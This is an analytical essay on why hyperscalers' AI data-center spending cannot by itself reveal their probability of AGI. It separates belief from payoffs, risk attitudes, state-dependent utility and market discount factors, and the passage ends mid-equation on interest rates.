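# Separating beliefs from risk attitudes and constraints when inferring AGI expectations from corporate investment

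## Corporate AI spending and the argument from spending to belief

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and the companies best placed to judge have commercial reasons to make it sound nearer or further away. Their spending may be better evidence of what they expect than their statements are. A handful of technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers for AI, and many commentators treat those sums as a measure of how soon the companies expect AGI. A company's investment depends on that expectation and also on what the company stands to gain, how much risk it will bear, what money and hardware it can get, and what its rivals do. Inferring its beliefs from its spending requires separating them from these other causes.

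### What the companies buy, and how much

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets. For AI, that means data centers and their equipment, including AI servers and, where the utility cannot supply enough electricity, on-site power equipment (Richter, *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex*). Some of these assets last much longer than others. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 about 65% of technical infrastructure spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest went on data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A server that Alphabet installed in 2026 would be out of use too early to earn anything from AGI that arrived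 in 2040.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending. They are usually called hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) took their spending figures for 2022 to 2025 mostly from regulatory filings. Their 2026 figures mainly reflect management forecasts made by June 2026, and their 2027 figures are their own estimates from contracts, leases and capacity plans.

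| Capex, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

Spending was flat until 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Forecast spending for 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with roughly 1.5% at the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom. The 2026 ratio is approximate because it compares the firms' worldwide spending with US output. The same five firms accounted for 13% of S&P 500 capex in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028, according to S&P Global (2026).

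The forecasts have already changed. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the same quarter, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Together the four spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Oracle, which Fitzgerald leaves out, spent another $28.5 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

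By the end of October, the four larger firms' guidance for 2026 totaled $720–740 billion: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. In January the total had been about $640 billion. Microsoft's figure fell by $5 billion between July and October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and there was no sign that its view of AI had changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put 2026 spending by five large technology companies at as much as $828 billion.

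The companies have described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". The investment bank Jefferies put the consensus for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at $1.04 trillion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). However, the bank's columnist Christopher Wood thinks the race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the consensus at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then nearly level until 2030. The research firm TrendForce, which adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the five American companies, forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

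### What the totals include

These totals are approximate because companies define capex differently. The main difference is how they treat finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Microsoft counts the full value of a new finance lease, Meta counts lease principal only as it is repaid, and Alphabet and Oracle count only cash payments for property and equipment, according to data notes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI therefore used company filings to rebuild the series with a single definition, cash purchases plus new finance leases, and found that capex grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025.

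Estimates of AI spending differ by tens of billions of dollars depending on the definition used. For the same five firms in 2025, Wachter and Wachter give $381 billion, Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time* gives $448 billion, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives nearly half a trillion. A rise to $755 billion in 2026 would be a 98% increase from the lowest of these estimates but 69% from Voronoi's. Anyone who infers a change in belief from a change in spending should at least check that the figures for both years use the same definition.

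Some of the spending is not for AI. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* points out that Amazon's total includes warehouses, trucks and a satellite constellation. That total was $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion was for AWS, its cloud business. Cloud spending also supports ordinary computing as well as AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) attributed about 75% of the spending then forecast for 2026 to AI infrastructure, but this is an outside estimate, and the companies do not publish the split.

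Capex also excludes some of the spending the companies have committed to. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. These commitments are some evidence of how far ahead Alphabet is prepared to plan, but they don't appear in a year's capex until the equipment arrives or the lease begins.

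### Two arguments from the same spending

The popular argument is that the hyperscalers must expect AI to take over a large share of paid work soon, because they keep spending on data centers. Data centers are expensive, and most of the hardware will lose its value within a few years. The profit it must earn before then looks too large for today's AI products to supply. The hyperscalers are also established companies with careful finance departments, and they see more of the demand for AI than outsiders do. The spending is certainly straining their finances. The combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

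A more careful version comes from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) reviews methods for forecasting AGI, including expert surveys, prediction markets and extrapolation from computing power. It describes large technology firms' investment as "an implicit forecast" and counts capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value, because it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose. It compares this investment with the AI boom of the 1980s, whose most ambitious single project, the knowledge base Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. According to 2026 guidance, four companies will spend more than 1,400 times that in one year.

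I put limited weight on that ratio. It shows that this is not a repeat of the 1980s at the same scale, but a company could spend this much because it expects AGI or because it expects a lot of ordinary cloud business.

 Sarma and colleagues attach no date or probability to the signal, and they give three reasons for doubting it:

- The firms that invest the most often make the boldest claims about AGI, so their forecasts and their budgets do not confirm each other independently.
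- A firm may spend because it would be catastrophic for a competitor to get there first, even if it has not concluded that AGI is close.
- A few companies hold most of the capital and have few comparably attractive places to put it, so the scale may owe as much to the structure of the market as to conviction.

The circularity worry fits some of these companies better than others. In a statement from Meta (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the third-quarter results as progress toward "personal superintelligence for everyone". Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence from Amazon or Google that quarter. Amazon, the biggest spender, defends its capex with a forecast that AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, points to demand that exceeds supply. Executives choose their words for shareholders, so their silence about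 AGI is weak evidence of what they privately think. Still, the reasons Amazon and Microsoft give would justify heavy spending even without AGI.

The opposite argument is that if AI labs believed AGI was a year or two away and worth anything like what they say, they would buy all the computing power they could finance, but they are buying less than that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed this point in a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI lab Anthropic. Amodei answered that a lab that bought on that scale and got the timing slightly wrong could go bankrupt. At Davos in January, he had predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years.

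Both arguments compare actual spending with spending that nobody has observed. The popular one depends on how much a company would invest if it did not expect AGI, and Patel's depends on how much a lab would invest if it did. Both can be right, in which case the companies' beliefs lie somewhere in between. The two groups' spending also overlaps, because labs rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on large commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of Amazon's capex may reflect its customers' expectations of AI and its own confidence that they will pay.

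### The concepts behind the inference

Revealed preference is economists' term for inferring what someone wants or believes from what they choose. Wachter and Wachter apply it to the hyperscalers. They assume that the last dollar of investment just breaks even, then ask how productive AI would have to become for that to be true.

The break-even test uses net present value, which is an investment's expected future cash flows, discounted to today, minus its cost. Suppose a firm can spend 100 on capacity worth 400 in present value if AGI arrives within the capacity's life and 60 if it does not. If the firm puts the chance of that arrival at 20%, the capacity is worth 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 60 = 128 on average, for a net present value of 28. At 5%, the capacity is worth 77, and the firm would lose 23 on average.

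The 20% is a subjective probability, a person's degree of confidence that something will happen. We can't calculate a frequency from past arrivals of AGI because there haven't been any, so two well-informed executives can reasonably assign different probabilities.

Risk aversion means preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. A risk-averse owner would rather have 128 for certain than the capacity in the example, and a sufficiently risk-averse one would refuse to invest. An observer who ignored risk aversion would mistake the refusal for doubt about AGI.

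A quantity is identified if the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. The firm's belief in the example is not identified, because the investment is worthwhile at both 20% and 60%. An observer who sees the firm spend 100 cannot tell which of the two it believes, even after seeing a thousand identical purchases.

Sarma and colleagues note that, in general, two people who accept the same forecast may act differently because they have different values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. It is hard to infer a company's forecast from its spending because two companies with different forecasts may also make the same investment.

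### Probability, date and size

An analyst might want to infer any of three easily confused things from spending. The first is the probability of AGI by a given date. The example concerns this probability, with the date set at the end of the capacity's life. If a company installs a server in 2026 and it lasts six years, the date is 2032.

An expected arrival date is harder to infer from spending. Two firms could both give AGI a 20% chance by 2032, with the same odds in each year until then, while one puts the chance at 50% by 2040 and the other doesn't reach 50% until 2070. They would value the same six-year servers identically. Their spending on buildings, which can last for decades, might differ, but buildings take a smaller share of the money. A firm that thinks AGI may never come also has no average arrival date, which is one reason to ask for a median instead.

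Forecast dates also depend heavily on the definition of AGI. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A data center earns its return when customers pay for its services, so its owner may care more about adoption than about when a laboratory first builds AGI.

The third possible target is the expected size of AI's economic effect, which is closest to what Wachter and Wachter estimate. In their model, the investment projected through 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. They assume, rather than infer from capex, a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of the next two years. A 2.7-fold rise does not correspond to any particular date for AGI, since systems well short of AGI might produce it. Different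 combinations of size and probability can also have the same expected value. In the example, a 10% chance of capacity worth 740 and a 20% chance of capacity worth 400 both have an expected value of 128.

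## Why one investment is consistent with many beliefs

The firm in the earlier example can pay 100 for capacity worth 400 with AGI and 60 without it. We assume for now that it cares only about expected value. If it buys, an observer who knows these payoffs can calculate the lowest probability of AGI that would justify the purchase.

### The break-even probability

Write A for the payoff with AGI, N for the payoff without it, and p for the firm's probability of AGI. The purchase is worth making if

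pA + (1 − p)N ≥ 100, which rearranges to p ≥ (100 − N) / (A − N).

The break-even probability is the firm's loss if AGI does not arrive, divided by the difference AGI makes to the capacity's value. With A = 400 and N = 60, this is 40/340, or 11.8%. The purchase is consistent with any probability of AGI from 11.8% to 100%.

In practice the observer doesn't know the payoffs either. Companies do not publish what they expect a data center to earn with and without AGI, and the figures that matter are the company's own estimates, even if they are wrong. The break-even probability is sensitive to both:

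| | N = 40 | N = 60 | N = 80 | N = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = 200 | 37.5% | 28.6% | 16.7% | 0% |
| A = 400 | 16.7% | 11.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| A = 1,000 | 6.3% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0% |

If N is 100, ordinary business pays for the capacity, so the purchase is not evidence of what the firm expects from AGI. Amazon and Microsoft defend their spending in roughly these terms. If instead AGI would only double the firm's money, so that A is 200, the break-even probability rises to 28.6%.

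A change in N moves the break-even probability more than an equal change in A. Raising N from 60 to 80 cuts the probability from 11.8% to 6.3%, while raising A by 20 cuts it only to 11.1%. Estimates of A probably vary far more, since nobody has seen the returns from AGI, but an analyst can at least study ordinary cloud demand to estimate N.

A real firm also chooses how much to buy. If each further unit of capacity earns less than the one before, the firm stops where the last unit breaks even, as Wachter and Wachter assume, and the inequality becomes an equation. The equation yields a single probability only if the observer knows the last unit's value with AGI (A) and without it (N). If that unit costs 100 and is worth 50 without AGI, the firm's probability of AGI is 20% if the unit is worth 300 with AGI, but 10% if it is worth 550.

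### Trading the date against the payoff

A firm that expects AGI early and one that expects it late can both have good reason to buy the same servers if they also expect different payoffs. Suppose the servers last six years and earn 10 a year without AGI, or 60 in total. AGI raises their earnings from when it arrives until they wear out. For simplicity, earnings are not discounted.

If AGI arrives at the end of year two and adds 85 a year, the servers earn an extra 340 over their remaining four years. They earn the same extra amount if it arrives at the end of year five and adds 340 in the one year left. In both cases A is 400 and the break-even probability is 11.8%. With discounting, the late arrival would have to add more than 340 to match the early one.

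A firm that is unsure of the date faces the same trade-off. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any given year if it has not arrived already, and let m be the amount it then adds to each year's earnings. The expected extra earnings are

m × [5h + 4h(1 − h) + 3h(1 − h)² + 2h(1 − h)³ + h(1 − h)⁴],

and the firm breaks even when they equal 40, the gap between the cost of 100 and the ordinary earnings of 60. Each row below describes a firm that is only just willing to buy.

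| Chance of AGI each year | Chance within five years | First year by which AGI is more likely than not | Extra earnings a year at break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 10% | 35 | 137 |
| 5% | 23% | 14 | 57 |
| 10% | 41% | 7 | 30 |
| 20% | 67% | 4 | 17 |

All four firms make the same purchase, although their median estimates of when AGI will arrive range from four to 35 years away. The firm with the earliest estimate expects AGI to add less than twice the servers' ordinary earnings, while the firm with the latest expects it to add almost 14 times those earnings. Anyone who infers an arrival date from capital spending is therefore also assuming a payoff, even if they don't state it.

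### Probability and the value of money

Expected value treats a dollar as equally useful whether or not AGI arrives. Expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under uncertainty, allows it to be more useful in one case than the other. A state is one way the uncertainty might resolve, and utility measures how much the decision maker values an outcome. The decision maker multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of what they would receive in it, then adds the results.

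Probability and utility affect choice only through their product in each state. If we replace the probability p(s) of each state s with another positive probability q(s), and multiply utility in that state by p(s)/q(s), every product stays the same, and so does every choice. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, points out that an observer could not identify someone's real probabilities even from a complete record of their choices among such options.

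In the running example, buying the capacity gains 300 with AGI and loses 40 without it. Three firms with quite different beliefs weigh these amounts identically:

| Belief in AGI | Value of a dollar with AGI, relative to a dollar without |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 40% | 0.375 |

In each row the odds of AGI multiplied by the relative value of a dollar come to 0.25. The three firms would accept and refuse exactly the same investments. If λ (lambda) stands for the relative value in the right-hand column, the break-even probability becomes

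(100 − N) / [(100 − N) + λ(A − 100)].

It is 6.3% if a dollar is worth twice as much with AGI, 21.1% if it is worth half as much, and 57.1% if it is worth a tenth as much. Even an observer who knows both payoffs exactly cannot narrow the belief much without knowing λ. Risk aversion also reweights probabilities in this way, because it makes a dollar worth less in states where its owner is already rich.

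The same difficulty appears in statistical work. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies decision theory to the choices of large language models, fitted beliefs and utilities to choices under uncertainty. The choices gave precise estimates of expected utilities but poor estimates of the beliefs and utilities behind them, because a change in the beliefs could nearly cancel a change in the utilities. This result describes one fitted model, and the cancellation was approximate, whereas it is exact in the algebra above.

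### Savage's assumption and its critics

Economists have long inferred beliefs from bets. The usual justification comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 listed conditions under which a person's choices fit expected utility with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for all states. Two of these conditions restrict how tastes can vary between states. Roughly, a person who prefers one prize to another must prefer it in every state that matters to them, and which of two events they would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize.

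These postulates are weaker than they look. Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, put to Savage the case of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops it in detail. Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the odds, and a decision theorist tries to learn them by offering him bets on whether his wife survives. If she does, he values money in the ordinary way, at one unit of utility per dollar. Baccelli considers four ways he might value it if she dies:

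- He becomes cautious, and x dollars are worth √x. Suppose he puts the chance of her death at 50%. He would rather win $100 on an event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). With a $9 prize he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). His bets rank the two events inconsistently, although his beliefs never change.
- He becomes an ascetic and would rather not have money at all. He prefers a bet he cannot win to a bet on her death, so he seems to think her death less likely than something impossible.
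- He is devastated, and no sum matters to him. He will pay nothing for a bet on her death, and Savage's method assigns it a probability of zero, although he believes it is 50%.
- He is downhearted and enjoys each dollar half as much. He again believes the odds are even, but his bets imply a two-thirds chance that she lives.

The cautious and ascetic husbands break Savage's postulates, so an observer with enough data could notice that something was wrong. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of them, so checking their choices for consistency would not reveal the error. Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference about belief is that people give an event a probability above zero if their choices respond to what they would receive in it. For the firm in the example, if N is below 100, the purchase shows only that the firm thinks AGI is possible.

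The economist Edi Karni has pressed the objection for decades. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) quotes a 2008 passage where Karni says the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities rests on "the convention that the utility function be state-independent". Savage's postulates do not imply this convention, and no choice could confirm it. Karni and Philippe Mongin went further in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, arguing that the usual derived probabilities may be wrong even when a person's preferences look the same in every state.

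Savage accepted that the problem was serious, but told Aumann in a letter that Tsakas quotes, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along." He suggested describing outcomes more fully, so that "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies" count as different prizes. Baccelli objects that the method then requires preferences over impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and she lives" even if she dies.

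Other proposals use evidence beyond real choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, ask what the person would prefer if the states had given hypothetical probabilities. The answers provide information only on utility, so an analyst can use them to separate utility from probability in the real choices. With a company, that would mean asking executives how much they would invest if they knew the chance of AGI was 50%. This might be worth asking, but the answer would be another statement from an executive, and spending data were attractive because they didn't depend on such statements.

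Tsakas proposes a way to keep using bets. In a variation on the Smith case, a paralyzed man joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which treatment he had. The analyst offers her some bets on the treatment that pay only if he recovers, and others that pay only if he does not. Within each set, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so the analyst can infer her true conditional beliefs from her choices. Suppose she would put the chance he had the drug at two-thirds if he recovered and 40% if he did not. These average to the known 50% only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 37.5%, which implies that she puts it at 25% with the placebo.

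The equivalent for AGI would be an event that is informative about AGI but makes no difference to the company once it knows whether AGI has arrived. Such events are hard to find because most of the obvious candidates, like better chips or a jump in model performance, change a hyperscaler's profits directly. Someone would also have to get the company to take the side bets, since capex alone does not contain them.

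### Why AGI strains the assumption

For many investments, one can reasonably assume that a dollar is worth about the same in every state. A warehouse might succeed or fail, but its owner's life and the rest of the economy will be much the same either way. AGI could change both, and it is not obvious whether that would make a dollar worth more or less.

If AGI makes shareholders very rich and most goods cheap, an extra dollar may matter less to them, and a firm acting for them would invest less than its belief alone would justify. If AGI opens up unusually profitable investments, a dollar could be worth more then, and the firm would invest more. An executive who expects AGI to end in a catastrophe might think AGI very likely and still give it no weight in the budget, because the profits would be no use to anyone.

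The probability implied by a person's bets can even depend on which currency the bets pay in. Baccelli's 2019 paper describes an example, due to Schervish and colleagues, in which this happens because the exchange rate between two currencies depends on the event in question. Suppose a firm gives AGI a 20% chance and values dollars equally whether or not AGI arrives, but a unit of computing would fetch twice as many dollars if it did. The firm's bets would imply a belief of 20% if they paid in dollars but 33% if they paid in computing, because computing is worth more in the AGI state. To infer the firm's belief, an observer has to decide which unit keeps its value across both states, and it might be that neither does.

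The firm's other assets cause a similar distortion. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane and Winkler showed that the probabilities elicited from an expert through lotteries, scoring rules or promissory notes can depend on what else the expert stands to gain or lose from the event. A hyperscaler has a great deal at stake in AGI besides its newest data center. If AGI would ruin one of its existing businesses, new capacity works partly as insurance, and cautious owners might buy it at odds they would otherwise refuse. The same owners would want less new capacity if AGI would enrich the whole company.

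Wanting AGI for its own sake does not by itself distort the belief inferred from an investment. It adds a fixed amount of utility to one state, which leaves the inferred belief unchanged, as Tsakas notes, because only the value of extra money in each state affects a bet. An executive who would be delighted to see AGI, but values an extra dollar the same whether or not it arrives, bets the same way as one who is indifferent to AGI.

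That changes if the investment itself makes AGI more likely. Suppose the firm would value AGI at 1,000 apart from the revenue, and thinks buying the capacity raises the chance of AGI by one percentage point. The purchase is then worth an extra 10 to the firm, and the break-even probability falls from 11.8% to 8.8%. This is a real possibility for companies that train frontier models or supply the computing for them, but much less likely for a small cloud provider.

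Economists call this kind of influence over the event moral hazard. Jacques Drèze saw that it could also help, because an observer can learn what people want from how they use their influence. Baccelli shows that, under some further assumptions, choices then identify beliefs if they reveal enough different sets of probabilities, at least as many as there are states. With two states, AGI or no AGI, that means at least two. But the observer would have to watch the firm choose among many options that led it to change the odds of AGI by different amounts, and a capex total results from one such choice.

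### What a full record of demand can identify

Under stronger assumptions, choices can reveal both beliefs and attitudes to risk. *The identification of beliefs from asset demand* (Kubler and Polemarchakis, 2015) considers an investor who divides wealth between consumption today and assets that pay off later. The observer sees how much the investor consumes and how much of each asset the investor buys as prices and wealth vary, while the investor's beliefs stay fixed. The observer does not need to know the investor's utility function, or even what the investor expects the assets to pay.

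The proof starts from the condition for an optimal purchase of asset a:

β Σₛ πₛ rₐₛ u′(eₛ + Rₛy) = u′(x₀) qₐ.

On the left, πₛ is the investor's probability of state s, rₐₛ is what the asset pays in that state, eₛ is other income, Rₛy is the payoff of the whole portfolio y, and β is the weight on the future. On the right, qₐ is the asset's price and u′(x₀) is the value of an extra dollar of consumption today. If today's consumption changes while the portfolio stays fixed, the left side stays the same, so any change in the price the investor would pay comes from the change in u′(x₀). The utility function can therefore be recovered from how that price varies with today's consumption.

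With utility known, the observer lets the portfolio vary. Each state adds a curve to the left side of the equation, scaled by that state's probability. If no curve is a linear combination of the others, a condition called linear independence, only one set of probabilities fits the demand.

A small example shows why the variation matters. An investor can put any share of their wealth into capacity with the payoffs of 400 and 60, and keeps the rest in cash. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to the investor as their wealth grows. At a level of 2, a 1% rise in wealth makes an extra dollar worth about 2% less. The observer sees the investor put 23.3% of their wealth into capacity at a price of 100, then sees how much they put in when the price rises to 110.

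| Relative risk aversion | Belief in AGI that explains the 23.3% share | Share after the price rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 32% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 62% | 22.1% |

The original purchase is consistent with beliefs from 15% to 62%, but the four investors respond differently to the new price. The cautious believer hardly reacts, while the bold doubter sells nearly everything. These responses distinguish the investors only because the price change doesn't alter their beliefs and because the table uses one kind of utility function, whose only unknown is risk aversion.

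Kubler and Polemarchakis also give cases in which beliefs cannot be identified however much prices vary. If an investor has logarithmic utility, no other future income and only a single risky asset to buy, they spend the fraction β/(1 + β) of their wealth on it whatever they believe, which is 47% when β is 0.9. Identification can also fail if the investor's other income is uncertain and their utility has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their willingness to risk a given sum does not depend on their wealth.

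One of their examples applies directly to data centers. If the available assets pay in the same proportions in two states, demand can identify only the combined probability of the two. Suppose the capacity is worth 400 if AGI arrives and also 400 if ordinary AI products sell very well. The 11.8% is then the minimum combined probability of these two outcomes, and the purchase doesn't show how the firm divides that probability between them.

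Set against the theorem's requirements, a single capex decision falls short on nearly all of them:

| What the theorem requires | What one capex decision provides |
| --- | --- |
| Demand over a range of prices and wealth | One amount, at one set of prices |
| Beliefs that stay fixed while prices change | One moment; by the next budget, new models may have changed the firm's mind |
| One smooth utility function that applies in every state | No evidence about the value of money after AGI |
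| Consumption today, observed alongside asset purchases | No clear counterpart to a household's consumption |
| One investor who can buy freely at the market price | A board, managers and shareholders, who may face shortages of chips or power |
| Assets whose payoffs tell the states apart | Data centers that can earn from AGI or from ordinary demand |

The requirements grow if the firm is unsure which probabilities to use. *Identification of smooth ambiguity* (Polemarchakis, Selden and Song, 2025) extends the result to an investor who weighs several candidate probability distributions. Depending on the version of the model, the observer needs demand for an asset whose payoffs have the same probabilities under every candidate, an asset whose average payoff and variance differ under only one candidate, or both.

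Pooling data from the five hyperscalers over several years would cover more prices and levels of wealth, but it would not show one investor's demand under fixed beliefs, because the firms may disagree about AGI and each has probably changed its mind since 2022. Kubler and Polemarchakis extend their argument to total demand across investors, but the observer must still see how the total changes as each investor's wealth varies, and each investor's beliefs must stay fixed.

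## Market-implied and actual probabilities of AGI

Financial markets might provide an estimate of the missing λ, the value of a dollar if AGI arrives relative to a dollar if it doesn't. All five hyperscalers are listed companies, and a company that tries to maximize its share price should value future dollars as investors do, regardless of its executives' preferences.

### Converting market odds into real odds

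Economists write the price of any asset as

price = E[M × payoff],

where E is the expected value and M is the stochastic discount factor, which measures how much investors value an extra dollar in each future state relative to a dollar today. M is high in states where investors are short of money and low in states where they are rich. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain that such an M exists whenever markets offer no arbitrage, meaning no chance of a free and riskless profit.

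With two states, let M_A be the value of M with AGI and M_N its value without. If investors give AGI a probability p, an asset that pays $1 only with AGI costs pM_A, and one that pays $1 only without it costs (1 − p)M_N. AGI's share of the combined cost is its risk-neutral probability, q:

q = pM_A / [pM_A + (1 − p)M_N].

An investor indifferent to risk would have to believe q to pay the same prices. Write k for M_A/M_N, the market's version of the firm's λ. Then

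q / (1 − q) = k × p / (1 − p).

The risk-neutral odds are the real-world odds times k.

A firm that values projects at market prices uses q where the earlier calculations used p. Suppose 400 and 60 are present values at the riskless interest rate, and the managers put the chance of AGI at 20%. The capacity then has an expected value of 128. If k is 0.5, however, q is 11.1%, the market value is 97.8, and the firm declines to buy. If k is 2, q is 33.3% and the market value is 173.

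The break-even probability of 11.8% is therefore a threshold for q. The real-world threshold depends on k, just as it did on λ, and is 21% if k is 0.5 and 6% if k is 2. If a company applies its own hurdle rate instead of market discount rates, its investment reveals something other than q.

Economists usually calculate k by assuming constant relative risk aversion, γ. If AGI multiplies consumption by G, then k = G^(−γ). For example, if AGI doubles consumption and γ is 3, k is one-eighth and the real-world threshold is 52%. The table gives the threshold for other combinations of G and γ.

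| Effect of AGI on investors' consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by 25% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| No change | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Rises by 50% | 17% | 23% | 31% | 40% |
| Doubles | 21% | 35% | 52% | 68% |
| Rises tenfold | 57% | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with actual spending. It seems unlikely that every hyperscaler is 93% sure of AGI, so if they value projects this way, either they expect a much smaller rise in their investors' consumption or ordinary demand pays for most of the capacity.

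### Whether AGI makes a dollar worth more or less

The case for a k below 1 is that AGI would let people consume more on average, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. AI assets would then pay most when investors least need the money, so investors would demand a discount to hold them.

The opposing argument is that average consumption is the wrong measure because prices depend on the consumption of the people who trade the assets. Those people might lose their wages to AGI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this possibility. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper.

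In the model's baseline, a sudden jump in AI productivity raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. With relative risk aversion of 4, k is 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2. The dividends of AI companies more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. AI stocks therefore partially insure households against displacement, and households pay extra for them. If the jump has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI stocks sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks for 13.3 times. An observer who mistook the risk-neutral probability for the actual one would estimate the annual chance at about 3.1%, roughly three times the actual 1%.

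Chen assumes the size of the displacement and does not estimate it, so the model shows that k could exceed 1 but not that it does. The premium on AI stocks also depends on households being unable to buy founders' stakes, most shares in private AI companies, or shares in companies that do not exist yet. If they could buy these, they would share in the gains from AGI and most of the premium would disappear.

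This disagreement greatly affects what can be inferred from capex. With the same risk aversion of 4, the firm's real-world threshold is 4% if AGI cuts investors' consumption by a quarter and 68% if AGI doubles it. The inference depends mainly on whether the people who set asset prices would gain or lose from AGI, and studying data center budgets more closely won't settle that.

### States in which money is worthless

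Both arguments assume that someone will be alive to spend the money. Suppose investors believe that, by some date, there is a 20% chance of AGI that goes well, a 30% chance that AI has killed everyone, and a 50% chance of neither. A dollar is worth nothing after extinction, so M is zero in that state.

If k is 1 in the other two states and there is no ordinary discounting, a claim to $1 if AGI goes well costs 20 cents. A claim to $1 in every state costs 70 cents, because extinction would make it worthless too. The ratio of these prices implies a 28.6% chance of AGI, although investors believe the chance is 50%. Investors who ruled out extinction and gave AGI a 28.6% chance would produce the same ratio.

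Andrews and Farboodi derive the general result that the ratio of the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on investors' beliefs about states where M is above zero. Those states also exclude a post-scarcity world in which everyone has all they want and an extra dollar buys nothing of value.

Fear of extinction does affect the 70-cent price, since investors who expect to be dead pay less for any future dollar. But investors who were only impatient might pay the same amount, so we can't infer the probability of extinction from this price either. A firm's capex has the same limit, since it reflects only how the firm weighs outcomes in which someone survives to spend the profits.

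A higher risk of extinction pushes interest rates up, but a higher risk of an ordinary disaster, such as a war or a depression, pushes them down. Safe bonds still pay after an ordinary disaster, when their owners need the money badly, so a higher risk of one makes the bonds more valuable.

### What real interest rates imply

A riskless bond pays $1 with or without AGI, so in the two-state case its price is

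pM_A + (1 − p)M_N = M_N × [1 + p(k − 1)].

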